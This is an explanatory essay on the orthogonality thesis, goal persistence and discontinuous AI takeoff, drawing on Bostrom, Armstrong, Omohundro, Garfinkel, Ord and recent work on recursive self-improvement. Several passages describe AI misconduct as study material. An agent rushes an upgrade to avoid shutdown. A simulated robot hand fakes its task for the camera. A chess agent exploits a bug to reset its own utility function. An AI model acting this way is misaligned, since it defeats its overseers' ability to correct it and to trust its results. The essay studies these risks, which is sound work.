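# Do an AI's terminal goals survive a sudden jump in intelligence? The orthogonality thesis under discontinuous takeoff

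## What are terminal goals, orthogonality and a discontinuous takeoff?

The orthogonality thesis is a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence that a mind's intelligence places almost no limit on what goals it could pursue. A very capable system could devote itself to curing disease or to counting grains of sand. The usual wording comes from philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and people who worry about AI often use the thesis to argue against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be kind just because it was intelligent. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't settle what happens to a particular system whose intelligence increases greatly in a very short time. That case matters because people may have had a chance to examine the system's goals only while it was still weak.

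### Goals, and skill at reaching them

A terminal goal (Bostrom writes "final goal") is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a terminal goal. The stock example is an agent whose only terminal goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. Such an agent might study metallurgy, but only because better steel means more paperclips. If it found out that plastic clips were just as good for its purpose and cheaper to make, it would drop metallurgy for plastics engineering, and its terminal goal would not change. Bostrom expects any intelligent agent to revise its subgoals like this as it learns. An observer who sees only the agent's behaviour could easily mistake such a revision for a change in its terminal goal.

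Decision theorists write a terminal goal down as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For the paperclip agent the number is simply the count of paperclips. When it cannot be sure what an action will lead to, the agent picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

This is the average of the utilities $U$ of the possible outcomes $o$, weighted by each outcome's probability given the action. Suppose the agent can start bending wire now and be certain of 1,000 clips, or first spend a month studying metallurgy, with a 60% chance of ending up with 5,000 clips and a 40% chance of only 500. Studying first has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5,000 + 0.4 × 500 = 3,200, so the agent studies. Metallurgy appears nowhere in $U$, so studying it is valuable only because it changes the probabilities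 of the outcomes.

The formula also separates intelligence from goals. A more intelligent agent has more accurate probabilities and thinks of more and better actions, while $U$ could be any function. Bostrom uses "intelligence" in roughly this way, to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is deliberately narrower than the everyday meaning. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would therefore choose great suffering on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since the man could still be a superb planner, and planning ability is what matters for predicting what a system will do.

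A utility function is an idealisation that separates a system's goal from its skill. A trained system need not contain an identifiable $U$, and much of the dispute over sudden jumps is about how well this idealisation fits real systems.

### The thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". On a graph with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other, more or less every point is an agent that could exist in principle. His examples include an AI that cares only about counting the sand grains on the island of Boracay and one that calculates digits of pi forever. He thinks such goals would be easier to build into an AI than human-like values.

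The orthogonality thesis draws on David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an agent could learn every fact and still have no motive to want something new. Bostrom uses this view as support but doesn't depend on it, because the thesis would also hold if beliefs could sometimes motivate action but a strong enough standing desire could always override that motivation.

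The phrase "more or less" allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The second exception involves a mind that changes over time, which a single point on Bostrom's graph doesn't show. An agent that becomes more intelligent might move straight up the graph or drift sideways into other goals. Goal persistence is the claim that it moves straight up, keeping its terminal goals as its intelligence rises. Someone can accept orthogonality, which itself comes in weaker and stronger versions, and reject persistence. Bostrom also cautions that a combination of intelligence and goals can be possible without being easy to build.

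### The intelligence explosion

The classic argument for expecting a steep rise dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed people at all such activities would therefore be better at designing machines too. It could design an even better machine, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) spells out the repetition that Good left implicit. One AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at building AIs than the one before. The more capable system at each step is the successor, whether the old system rewrites itself or trains a new one. Researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement.

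Whether the loop explodes depends on how strongly each gain feeds the next. Ord starts from the equation that economists tend to use, in which $A$ is capability and its rate of growth depends on some power of its current level:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=kA^{p}$$

Growth is exponential when $p = 1$, like compound interest, and slower when $p$ is below 1. When $p$ is above 1, the curve has a vertical asymptote, a date by which capability in the model is infinite. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes in the infinity. The equation must stop fitting before that date, and people disagree about how much of the growth it describes. Ord also shows that the equation leaves out an intermediate case. If the growth rate is proportional to $A\log A$, capability outgrows every exponential but never reaches an asymptote.

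Ord's main addition is the generation time, the time it takes to go from one system to its successor, which a smooth curve doesn't show. He shows that if the generation time stays fixed, there can be no vertical asymptote, however large the improvements become. The slope of progress is the size of each improvement divided by the time it takes, so for the slope to become vertical, that time must shrink rapidly toward zero.

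### Three meanings of "sudden"

A discontinuous takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman ability so abrupt that people can observe or correct few or no systems in between. Writers who call such a rise "sudden" may mean any of three things, and a rise can be sudden in one sense but not in the others.

Researchers often describe a takeoff by its speed in calendar time. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), discusses later work in which Bostrom calls a takeoff "fast" if it happens within minutes, hours or days, and "moderate" if it takes months or years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), by more than twenty researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration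 that squeezes years of AI progress into months or less.

A rise can also happen in one large step, which leaves a wide gap between a system and its immediate successor. Step size is different from speed. In Ord's terms of rise over run, the same slope can come from small improvements in quick succession or big ones at long intervals. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which condenses many benchmark results into a single score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Anthropic gained those 16 points over a series of models. A laboratory that gained them in a single training run would have taken a large step, even if the run had lasted as long as the whole series.

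An AI's intelligence could also rise without anyone watching closely. Chan and colleagues point out that AI companies use their newest systems internally first, so much of the automation of AI research could happen out of outsiders' sight. Insiders may not see much either, because as people do less of the research, they could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find problems. There may then be many intermediate systems that nobody has properly examined.

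Speed alone does not change a system's goals. If a system went through a thousand small improvements in one week, and its developers could reliably inspect every version before making the next, they would know as much about its goals at the end as if the process had taken ten years. Speed matters because it makes that inspection so hard. Step size affects more directly whether a goal survives. With a wide gap between a system and its successor, more of the old machinery is removed at once, including whatever held the goal or gave it its effect, and tests on the old system become a poorer guide to the new one. The lack of observation affects whether anyone could tell what had happened in time to act. Ord links step size to observation, worrying that larger jumps per model release would remove society's chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems.

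An AI's goals may not persist even if its intelligence grows in small steps. If each successor's goals differ slightly from those of the one before, then after many successors the goals can be far from the original ones. But small steps give people more chances to notice the change than a sudden jump would.

### Is a jump likely?

Thorstad thinks the case for a discontinuous takeoff is weak. He grants for the sake of argument that "general intelligence" is a coherent notion and that machines may come near the human level. He disputes the assumption that growth would then keep accelerating until machines were several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Exponential growth is too slow for this, since even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Defenders therefore tend to rely on hyperbolic curves, which reach infinity in a finite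 time. In the model Bostrom published in 2014, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Thorstad notes that a well-known model from 1960 fitted such a curve to world population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

He gives five reasons for doubt, and the one with the most data behind it is that good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, from 1971 to 2014, but they needed enormous increases in labour and capital because research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold. If AI research goes the same way, each successor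 will find the next improvement harder and the loop may slow to a halt.

That puts a fair burden of proof on the other side, but it does not settle the matter, because better or cheaper AI systems also add to the research workforce in this loop. Chan and colleagues compare the growth of that workforce with the growing difficulty of the problems, using a ratio called the returns to research effort. Above 1, the growth in the workforce outweighs the added difficulty and progress speeds up. They use estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for three subfields of AI research fall between 1.2 and 1.9. On the averages of those estimates, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress is ten times today's after about 17 months.

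These estimates are uncertain, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The 90% intervals for two of the three subfields extend well below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. The 17-month figure applies only after AI has fully automated AI research, and only if no other bottleneck appears, although experiments need computing power and a large training run can take three months or more. The data also come from years when computing power was growing very quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from computing power instead. The averaged figures strengthen that suspicion, because they imply that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. In the economic theory behind the equation, as Ord describes it, output should less than double because extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work.

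Cunningham and colleagues ask about the present instead. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems could keep speeding up AI progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. In their model this requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

- the return to research, which they put at about 1;
- the extra research effort that one more unit of capability brings;
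- the extra capability that a proportional gain in algorithmic efficiency brings, about 6.5 on the Epoch scale.

So the quantity in the middle has to exceed 1/6.5, or roughly 0.15, which means each additional point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. If all of that gain came with the 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it works out at about 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain.

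They reject Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, since it need not if ideas get harder to find or some input runs short. An acceleration could also stay narrow, with AI getting rapidly better at optimising algorithms and much more slowly at anything else. They conclude that feedback loops are not strong enough at the moment but seem to be strengthening. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

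Chan and colleagues, writing later the same month, accept that AI research has not reached the threshold but argue that the gap is closing. They note that Anthropic reports a rise from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026 in the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision. Some of these authors work for the companies concerned, so they can see more of the evidence but also have a stake in how people interpret it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes observers who don't see this as the start of Good's loop. They regard AI tools in a human-run research process as more mundane, comparable to the move from paper to spreadsheets. Forecasters were also cautious, at least in August 2025. In a survey from that month that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance,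 and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of prediction) an 8% chance, that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029.

A self-sustaining acceleration within a few years is therefore a serious possibility, but nobody has shown that it is likely. Almost all of this evidence is about speed, which is the sense of "sudden" that matters least to goals. How large a step a given speed implies depends on Ord's generation time. Long training runs would slow an explosion down but make each of its steps larger. If training runs still took three months while progress went ten times as fast as today, each new model would be two and a half years of present-day progress ahead of the last. If developers instead kept improving the same model after its initial training, which Chan and colleagues mention as a way around long runs, the same progress could come in small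 steps.

People disagree about what would happen to a system's goals over such a step. One view is that a capable agent keeps its terminal goals, because it can foresee that losing them would prevent them from being achieved and it has the skill to avoid losing them. The other view is that a large enough jump breaks the link between the goals before and after it, so the earlier system's goals and behavior don't reliably predict what the later system will pursue.

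## Does the orthogonality thesis say that goals stay the same as intelligence rises?

No, the thesis is about which agents could exist, not what happens to one agent's goals over time. Bostrom's graph makes the two easy to confuse, because people can picture an agent moving up the intelligence axis while its position on the goal axis stays fixed.

### Possible agents and upgrades

Let $I(a)$ be the intelligence of an agent $a$, and let $G(a)$ be its terminal goal. Leaving aside the words "more or less", the orthogonality thesis is:

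$$\forall i\;\forall g\;\exists a:\quad I(a)=i\ \text{ and }\ G(a)=g$$

For every level of intelligence $i$ and every goal $g$, there is at least one possible agent that has both. Nothing in the formula refers to time or change. Goal persistence needs something extra, an upgrade rule $T$ that takes an agent and returns the more intelligent agent it becomes. An agent $a$ keeps its goal through an upgrade if:

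$$I(T(a))>I(a)\quad\text{and}\quad G(T(a))=G(a)$$

$T$ stands for the upgrade, such as more training, a rewrite of the system's own code or the construction of a successor. Whether the goal persists therefore depends on the kind of upgrade as well as the agent.

Take a small world with three levels of intelligence and three goals: making paperclips (A), calculating digits of pi (B) and counting grains of sand (C). That gives nine combinations, and suppose that agents of all nine kinds can exist. Orthogonality is then true in this world. Now suppose that upgrades work as follows, where A1 is an agent with goal A at level 1:

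| Level before the upgrade | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 becomes **B2** | B1 becomes B2 | C1 becomes C2 |
| 2 | A2 becomes A3 | B2 becomes B3 | C2 becomes C3 |

Every paperclip agent at level 1 becomes a pi calculator when it reaches level 2. A2, the paperclip agent at level 2, is still possible. A developer could build it from scratch, and it would keep making paperclips at level 3, but no level 1 agent becomes A2 by upgrading. A harsher rule could change every agent's goal to B at its first upgrade, and all nine agents would still be possible.

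Goals could also persist even if orthogonality were false. If paperclips were the only goal that any mind could have, for example, every agent would keep its goal through every upgrade. So neither orthogonality nor persistence implies the other. But A1 can reach level 3 with its goal intact only if A3 is possible. Orthogonality implies that A3 is possible, but A1 could still lose its goal for other reasons.

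A goal change therefore doesn't refute the thesis. If a laboratory upgraded a paperclip agent and it turned to digits of pi, or if the agent rewrote its own utility function under outside pressure, that would count only against goal persistence in that case. Refuting orthogonality would require showing that a combination of intelligence and goal is impossible to build by any method. A moral truth that motivated every mind intelligent enough to understand it would rule out many such combinations. A few odd cases would not be enough, since the thesis's "more or less" allows for exceptions. Repeated goal changes could still be indirect evidence against the thesis. If every attempt to make an A2 failed, including attempts to build one from scratch, it would be reasonable to suspect that A2 was impossible.

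### Weak and strong orthogonality

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that for any tractable goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it. Arbital explains "tractable" by imagining aliens who pay a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips for the money, so a mind that simply wanted paperclips could work it out too. Making the number of apples on a table both even and odd at once is not a tractable goal, because nobody could do it for any payment.

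The strong form is that such an agent needs no extra complexity, inefficiency or mental defect, so the agent is as tractable as its goal. This could be false even if the weak form were true. Perhaps an agent could stay devoted to paperclips only if a blind spot kept it from noticing how pointless they were, and perhaps the blind spot would limit its intelligence. A superintelligence that made paperclips for the aliens' money would not need the blind spot, so it could be much more capable.

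The strong form comes closer to implying that goals persist. According to Arbital, it would count against orthogonality if agents had special difficulty working out how to keep pursuing a goal, or what kind of successor would pursue it, whenever the goal was something other than kindness to all sapient life. The strong form therefore implies that, for any given goal, some design can keep it without special trouble. It does not imply that every design can, since Arbital limits the thesis to "at least one possible agent". Arbital's example of an exception is AIXI-tl, a theoretical design that can care only about functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and could not easily be adapted to care about diamonds in the outside world. Even if a stable design exists for every goal, the system that a laboratory has actually trained may not be one of them.

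Arbital also cautions that some agents' "apparent utility functions" may shift as their intelligence increases. This could happen in two ways. An upgrade might replace one terminal goal with another. Or the agent might have had a more complicated goal all along, such as making paperclips until it can build a telescope and then studying stars, and observers had seen only the first part. The two cases would look the same from outside, and neither contradicts the orthogonality thesis.

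The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has a doubt that does threaten the strong form of the thesis. According to Arbital, he sees a significant probability that only some tractable goals can be stable under reflection in a powerful AI with limited computing power. A goal is stable under reflection if an agent that examines and modifies itself does not end up abandoning it. Christiano suggested that such an AI might be able to supervise its own retraining adequately only if its goals were about its sense data. He did not think this was the most likely outcome, but in a discussion of the entry he called 99% confidence in the thesis far too high. If he is right, there are some goals that no efficient, self-improving agent could have, because such agents would not keep them. The Arbital entry describes this as bad news, since human-friendly goals might be among them.

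### Bostrom's "dynamical constraints"

Bostrom allows for something similar when he writes that minds able to modify themselves may face "dynamical constraints". He gives the example of an intelligent mind that wants to be stupid. Such a mind is possible, but it would not stay intelligent for long.

*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) compares this passage with the version in Bostrom's later book, *Superintelligence*. Bostrom called the constraints on combining intelligence and goals "weak" in 2012 but dropped the word in 2014. The essay argues that a vast range of goals are self-undermining and could not persist at many levels of intelligence, and that this defeats the thesis instead of merely qualifying it. It may well be right about persistence, but the conclusion does not follow, because an agent can have a goal that it is about to lose. The essay's argument about memory is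 better, since a simple mind cannot have a goal that does not fit in its memory. But this rules out combinations at the lowest levels of intelligence, and a jump in intelligence moves a system away from those levels.

Bostrom treats goal stability as an assumption separate from the orthogonality thesis. He suggests that we could predict what a superintelligence will do from what its designers wanted, provided they can engineer it so that it "stably pursues" the goal they set. He also considers an AI copied from a human brain, which might keep some of that person's motivations after an upgrade to superintelligence, but he warns that the copying or the later enhancement could easily corrupt them. He would have no reason to worry about this if orthogonality guaranteed that goals persist. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on the book, notes that when Bostrom answers critics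 of the thesis, he supposes that programmers *could* give an AI final goals that are overwhelming and dynamically stable, and it stresses "could be". Bostrom's caution that a possible combination of intelligence and goals may be hard to build applies even to someone who already knows how to build the intelligence.

### Armstrong's argument

Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* gives the most detailed defence of the thesis. Armstrong argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal, with some exceptions. He concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, and he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use. An agent that needed twenty years each time it checked its goal, for example, could not function as an intelligent being. His claim is only about which agents are possible. He does not try to show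 that intelligence and goals can vary freely "in any dynamical sense", which he thinks would be hard even to define.

Armstrong's first step uses AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximises whatever reward signal its designer supplies. AIXI would serve any measurable goal equally well, but no computer could run it. He therefore imagines a super-agent of this kind, with some goal $G$, that tries to design an AI that could exist in the real world and would accomplish $G$. If the super-agent could succeed, then a highly intelligent real-world AI with goal $G$ is possible, even though the super-agent itself is not.

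Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis has to claim that there is a goal $G$ that no efficient real-world algorithm could have. It would follow that the super-agent could not build an AI with that goal. Neither could a human society that badly wanted to, even with a million years and enormous resources. No course of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and no evolutionary pressure could produce one either. A rich and highly motivated society could not even achieve $G$ by its own efforts, since Armstrong counts the society itself as an algorithm. He finds this last consequence contrary to everything known about human nature. He acknowledges that these are not independent arguments, since they all follow from denying that such an algorithm can exist, but they show how much someone who denies it has to believe.

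Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable when it comes to superintelligences that people could actually build, because some process has to produce them and the process might not reach every goal. He considers two rival claims. Incompleteness is the claim that no superintelligence of human design could have goals from certain large categories. Convergence is the claim that every such superintelligence would end up with one of a small set of goals. He argues that a believer in convergence must accept all of the following for the vast majority of goals $G$:

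- a superintelligence with goal $G$ is possible;
- some entity with goal $G$ is capable of building a superintelligence;
- every attempt by that entity to give the superintelligence goal $G$ will fail, even if it knows about the danger and tries to avoid it;
- if the entity improves itself step by step instead, it cannot do so in a way that preserves $G$.

The last item is about persistence, and it does not appear in the online draft of the paper, *General purpose intelligence*. It is also easy to read too much into it. Convergence requires that preserving $G$ be impossible, so someone who rejects convergence need only hold that some self-improving agent could preserve it, even if most might fail. Armstrong raises that possibility. If an entity aims for $G$ and misses, he asks, why expect its successors to converge on a few goals when accidents and faulty engineering could scatter them over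 a much wider range? In that case orthogonality would still hold, even though goals would rarely persist.

Another of his arguments describes a way to add intelligence without changing the goal. Suppose that people can build an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the likely consequences of actions. They could then attach it to a human-level AI with goal $G$, which would ask what each option would lead to and choose the one that best served $G$. The combined system would be superintelligent, but the part that held the goal would be unchanged. The goal would persist by construction, though this relies on the Oracle being accurate and the human-level AI knowing what to ask.

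Armstrong also imagines a committee of human-level AIs that is devoted to $G$ and checks everything a superintelligence does. He admits that this works only if the superintelligence is moderately superhuman, since a "fantastically superhuman" one could trick or seduce any such committee. A discontinuous takeoff could skip the moderate range.

### From possible to likely

In his draft, Armstrong concluded that if people could build superintelligent AIs at all, they could build them with more or less any goals. In the published paper, he claims only that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on what those goals could be. He says his arguments make the thesis more likely to hold for AIs that people could build, but don't prove it.

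Critics object that even this wording encourages readers to confuse what is possible with what is likely. "Extremely little constraint" could mean that very few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible. It could also mean that people can infer almost nothing about an AI's goals from its intelligence, a much stronger claim that Armstrong's arguments do not support. The name "orthogonality" adds to the confusion because many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Developers use particular methods rather than picking AIs at random from the space of possible minds, and most of them would like to avoid a catastrophe. Intelligence and goals could therefore be strongly correlated among the AIs they build, even if every combination were possible. Armstrong's arguments against convergence refute a far stronger claim than his critics need to make.

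This objection seems right, but it matters little for Armstrong's purposes, since he sees his paper's practical relevance mainly as a warning to AI designers that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals. It matters more for anyone who uses the thesis as a forecast. People make the same mistake about whether goals persist when they use a claim about which agents are possible to predict what one agent will become. This mistake can reassure people as easily as alarm them. One person reasons that an AI that wants paperclips now will still want them when it is superintelligent. Another reasons that a helpful AI will stay helpful, because intelligence and goals are independent.

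### Giving a system its goals and its capabilities

In a 2020 interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, the researcher accepts that people could in principle design a system that pursues a bizarre goal very effectively. But he rejects what he calls the "deadline picture", in which one project makes AI more and more intelligent while a separate project works out what goals to give it, and disaster may follow if the second doesn't finish in time. This picture relies on the process orthogonality thesis, the idea that a system gets its capabilities and its goals through independent processes.

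Garfinkel thinks a system's goals and capabilities are usually entangled. A simple thermostat contains a metal strip that expands with heat and cuts off the current at a certain temperature. The strip makes the device behave as if it were trying to keep the temperature steady, and also makes it able to do so. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue wrote rules and search procedures that made it act as though it wanted to win and made it good at winning. A system trained by reinforcement learning starts out behaving almost at random, with no recognisable goal, and feedback then shapes its goals and competence together.

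Some of this follows from how Garfinkel defines a goal. He says a system has a goal if it makes sense to explain its behaviour as an attempt to achieve something, and a system with no competence won't seem to be attempting anything. Other designs separate goals from competence more cleanly. If an AI consults an explicit utility function, a programmer can replace that function without changing the planner. But his point about training holds under any definition. The same feedback adjusts the same parameters, and nothing marks one adjustment as a change of goal and another as a change of skill. *Orthogonality is expensive* takes a middle position, that people and powerful deep-learning systems are modular to differing degrees but not fully orthogonal. The more separate a system's goal is from the rest of the system, the easier it should be to upgrade the rest without changing the goal.

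If process orthogonality were true of trained systems, preserving a goal through an upgrade would take almost no extra work, because the upgrade could add capability without changing the goal. Entanglement between capability and goals removes that reason to expect persistence. Goals won't necessarily get worse, though, since the training that makes a system more capable might also bring its goals closer to what the developers want.

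That is roughly what Garfinkel expects. He imagines developers who train a house-cleaning robot in simulation and reward it only for removing dust. The robot learns to throw out dusty valuables and rip open couch cushions. Nobody would want it in a real house, so the developers don't have a useful cleaning robot until they find a better way to convey what they want. Slow progress on goals therefore delays capable products, which makes the deadline less urgent. He admits that this protection is weaker where mistakes are harder to see. An AI that plans cities might seem to want roughly what a human planner wants, and people might adopt its plans before they noticed the difference.

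All this depends on developers having time to notice problems. Garfinkel expects the dust robot's developers to see the problem well before it becomes "a superintelligent dust destroyer". He also mentions a simulated robot hand that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only looked as if it were handling the object. If progress is gradual, people will see crude deceptions like this one before dangerous ones, and can test remedies on weaker systems. He is also reassured that small changes to a neural network's parameters don't usually produce radically different behaviour.

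A sudden jump would remove much of this reassurance. The process that added the new capabilities could also reshape the goals, and the first version people could test might already be far more capable than its testers. Garfinkel put the chance of a really large jump below 10%, a figure he called somewhat made up. His estimate also predates the current evidence on AI-assisted research by years. After such a jump, people might not be able to correct the result. The system would keep its old goals only if the upgrade happened to preserve them, or if the system itself aimed to keep them and knew how.

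## Would a capable agent choose to keep its goals?

A capable agent would have a reason to keep most goals, since an agent that stops wanting something usually stops working for it. Bostrom calls this reason goal-content integrity. The reason is instrumental, so the agent doesn't need to be attached to its goals or value consistency. An agent that makes paperclips would avoid becoming one that calculates pi, because then it would no longer make paperclips. But other reasons can outweigh this one, and an agent might well risk a change to its goal for a large enough jump in intelligence.

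### Judging a new goal by the old one

The argument comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008), he claims that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Bostrom's version is shorter, and together they come to this:

1. An agent chooses between actions by how well it expects them to serve the terminal goals it has at the time of choosing.
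2. Some of those goals concern the future, so what the agent does later affects how far it achieves them.
3. What it does later will depend on the goals it has then.
4. A future self with different goals will usually do less for the present goals than a future self that shares them.

The agent therefore has a reason to prevent changes to its terminal goals. This argument depends mainly on the first premise. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a paperclip-making AGI (artificial general intelligence) that considers switching to thumbtacks. Because it hasn't switched yet, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and by that measure the old goal will almost always be better.

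The usual illustration is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee that he would kill some of them if he took it. Telling him that he would then enjoy killing and feel no remorse wouldn't change his mind, because he is deciding by the values he has now, and he cares about the victims.

The example is slightly misleading, because Gandhi also believes that murder is wrong, which gives him a second reason to refuse. A paperclip agent has no moral belief about paperclips, so if it refuses a similar pill, it does so only because it predicts that taking the pill would lead to fewer paperclips.

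Omohundro calls goal preservation a "drive", meaning a tendency that a system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests a psychological urge. He points out that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to file one.

Bostrom thinks goal-content integrity is in one sense more fundamental than survival. Software can copy itself and move between machines, so an AI may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. A paperclip agent could accept its own deletion if a better paperclip agent took its place. But it has reason to avoid being replaced by a successor with different goals, even one that keeps all its memories and runs on the same hardware.

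An agent can only protect a goal that it can identify. Omohundro points out in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that the first AI systems may have their goals buried in a complicated algorithm. He expects such a system to work out what its goals are and write them down explicitly, because its future versions will also modify themselves and will need to know what the modifications are for. Bostrom suggests that people often let their goals drift because they do not know precisely what those goals are. A system that began with vague or conflicting goals might therefore change them while clarifying them.

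### Gambling on an upgrade

Gandhi would gain nothing by taking a pill that made him want to kill people. Suppose instead that the pill would make him far better at saving lives, with only some risk of making him a killer. He would then have to weigh the benefit against the risk, and so would an AI considering an upgrade that might change its goals.

Say that a paperclip agent expects to make 100,000 paperclips if it stays as it is. If it upgrades and still wants paperclips afterwards, it will make 1,000,000. If it upgrades and loses the goal, it will make only 10,000 before turning to something else. Let $p$ be the chance that the goal survives. Upgrading has the higher expected utility if:

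$$1{,}000{,}000\,p+10{,}000\,(1-p)>100{,}000$$

This gives $p>90{,}000/990{,}000$, or about 9%. An agent with a 10% chance of keeping its goal would expect 109,000 paperclips from upgrading, so it should upgrade even though it will most likely stop caring about paperclips.

Such an agent gambles because the potential gain is so large, but it still has a strong reason to protect its goal. Raising $p$ from 10% to 20% would add 99,000 expected paperclips, almost as many as it would make without upgrading.

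The risk worth taking depends on the size of the jump. If the upgrade only doubled the agent's output to 200,000, the goal would need a 47% chance of survival for the upgrade to be worthwhile. If it multiplied output by a hundred, a 0.9% chance would be enough. So the same rule that makes an agent protect its goal can make it accept a greater risk of losing the goal when the jump is bigger. Bostrom doesn't discuss this gamble, but he describes a case where the gain would be enormous. An agent with fairly unbounded goals might be in a position to become the first superintelligence and shape the future to its liking, and he expects such an agent to place a very high value on improving its own intelligence.

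An agent with a different goal should sometimes be much more cautious about upgrading. Bostrom mentions an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. If it is already 99% sure it will succeed, it should not accept an upgrade with more than a 1% chance of making it abandon the task. An agent should also be more careful if losing its goal could turn it against what it used to value. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books. If it would save 100,000 books without the upgrade and 1,000,000 with it, but would destroy 1,000,000 if its goal flipped, the upgrade would need at least a 55% chance of preserving its goal.

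An agent may also be able to delay the upgrade and check it first. If checking raised the paperclip agent's chance of keeping its goal from 50% to 90%, its expected output would rise from 505,000 to 901,000. The check would be worthwhile even if the delay reduced that output by 40%. An agent in no hurry should therefore put a lot of effort into checking, if it can verify the result at all. It has more reason to upgrade without checking if a rival is about to overtake it or its developers are about to shut it down.

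These calculations assume that the agent maximises the expected number of paperclips. Bostrom describes instrumental reasons in terms of the chances that an agent realises its goal, which fits "make 32 paperclips" better than "make as many as possible". Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that such reasoning needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the two accounts he examines supports the dangerous conclusions people draw from it. An agent that promoted its goals without maximising an expected total might turn the gamble down.

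### Three ways to value a modification

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and looked for cases where it fails. In their model, an agent and its environment take turns. Each of the agent's actions combines something it does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. A policy is a rule that selects an action given everything that has happened so far. They deliberately overstated what a real system could do by letting the agent make any modification at any time.

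Without self-modification, the value of an action $a$ is:

$$Q(a)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,u+\gamma V\,]$$

Here $u$ is the utility of the next step, $V$ is the value of everything after it, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The formula is ambiguous when an agent can modify itself. The agent could calculate $u$ with its current utility function or its future one, and it may or may not account for changes in its own future behaviour.

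Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Its utility is the reward it receives for legal moves and wins. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command in place of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. To simplify, suppose that its utility is just the share of games it wins, that it wins 90% of them while it is trying, and that it would win none after the change. The three types of agent that Everitt and colleagues compare would then value the options like this:

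| Type of agent | How it values the future | Leave the utility function alone | Use the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have later | 0.9 | 1 |
| Ignorant | By its current utility function, assuming that its behaviour won't change | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Realistic | By its current utility function, allowing for how its behaviour will change | 0.9 | 0 |

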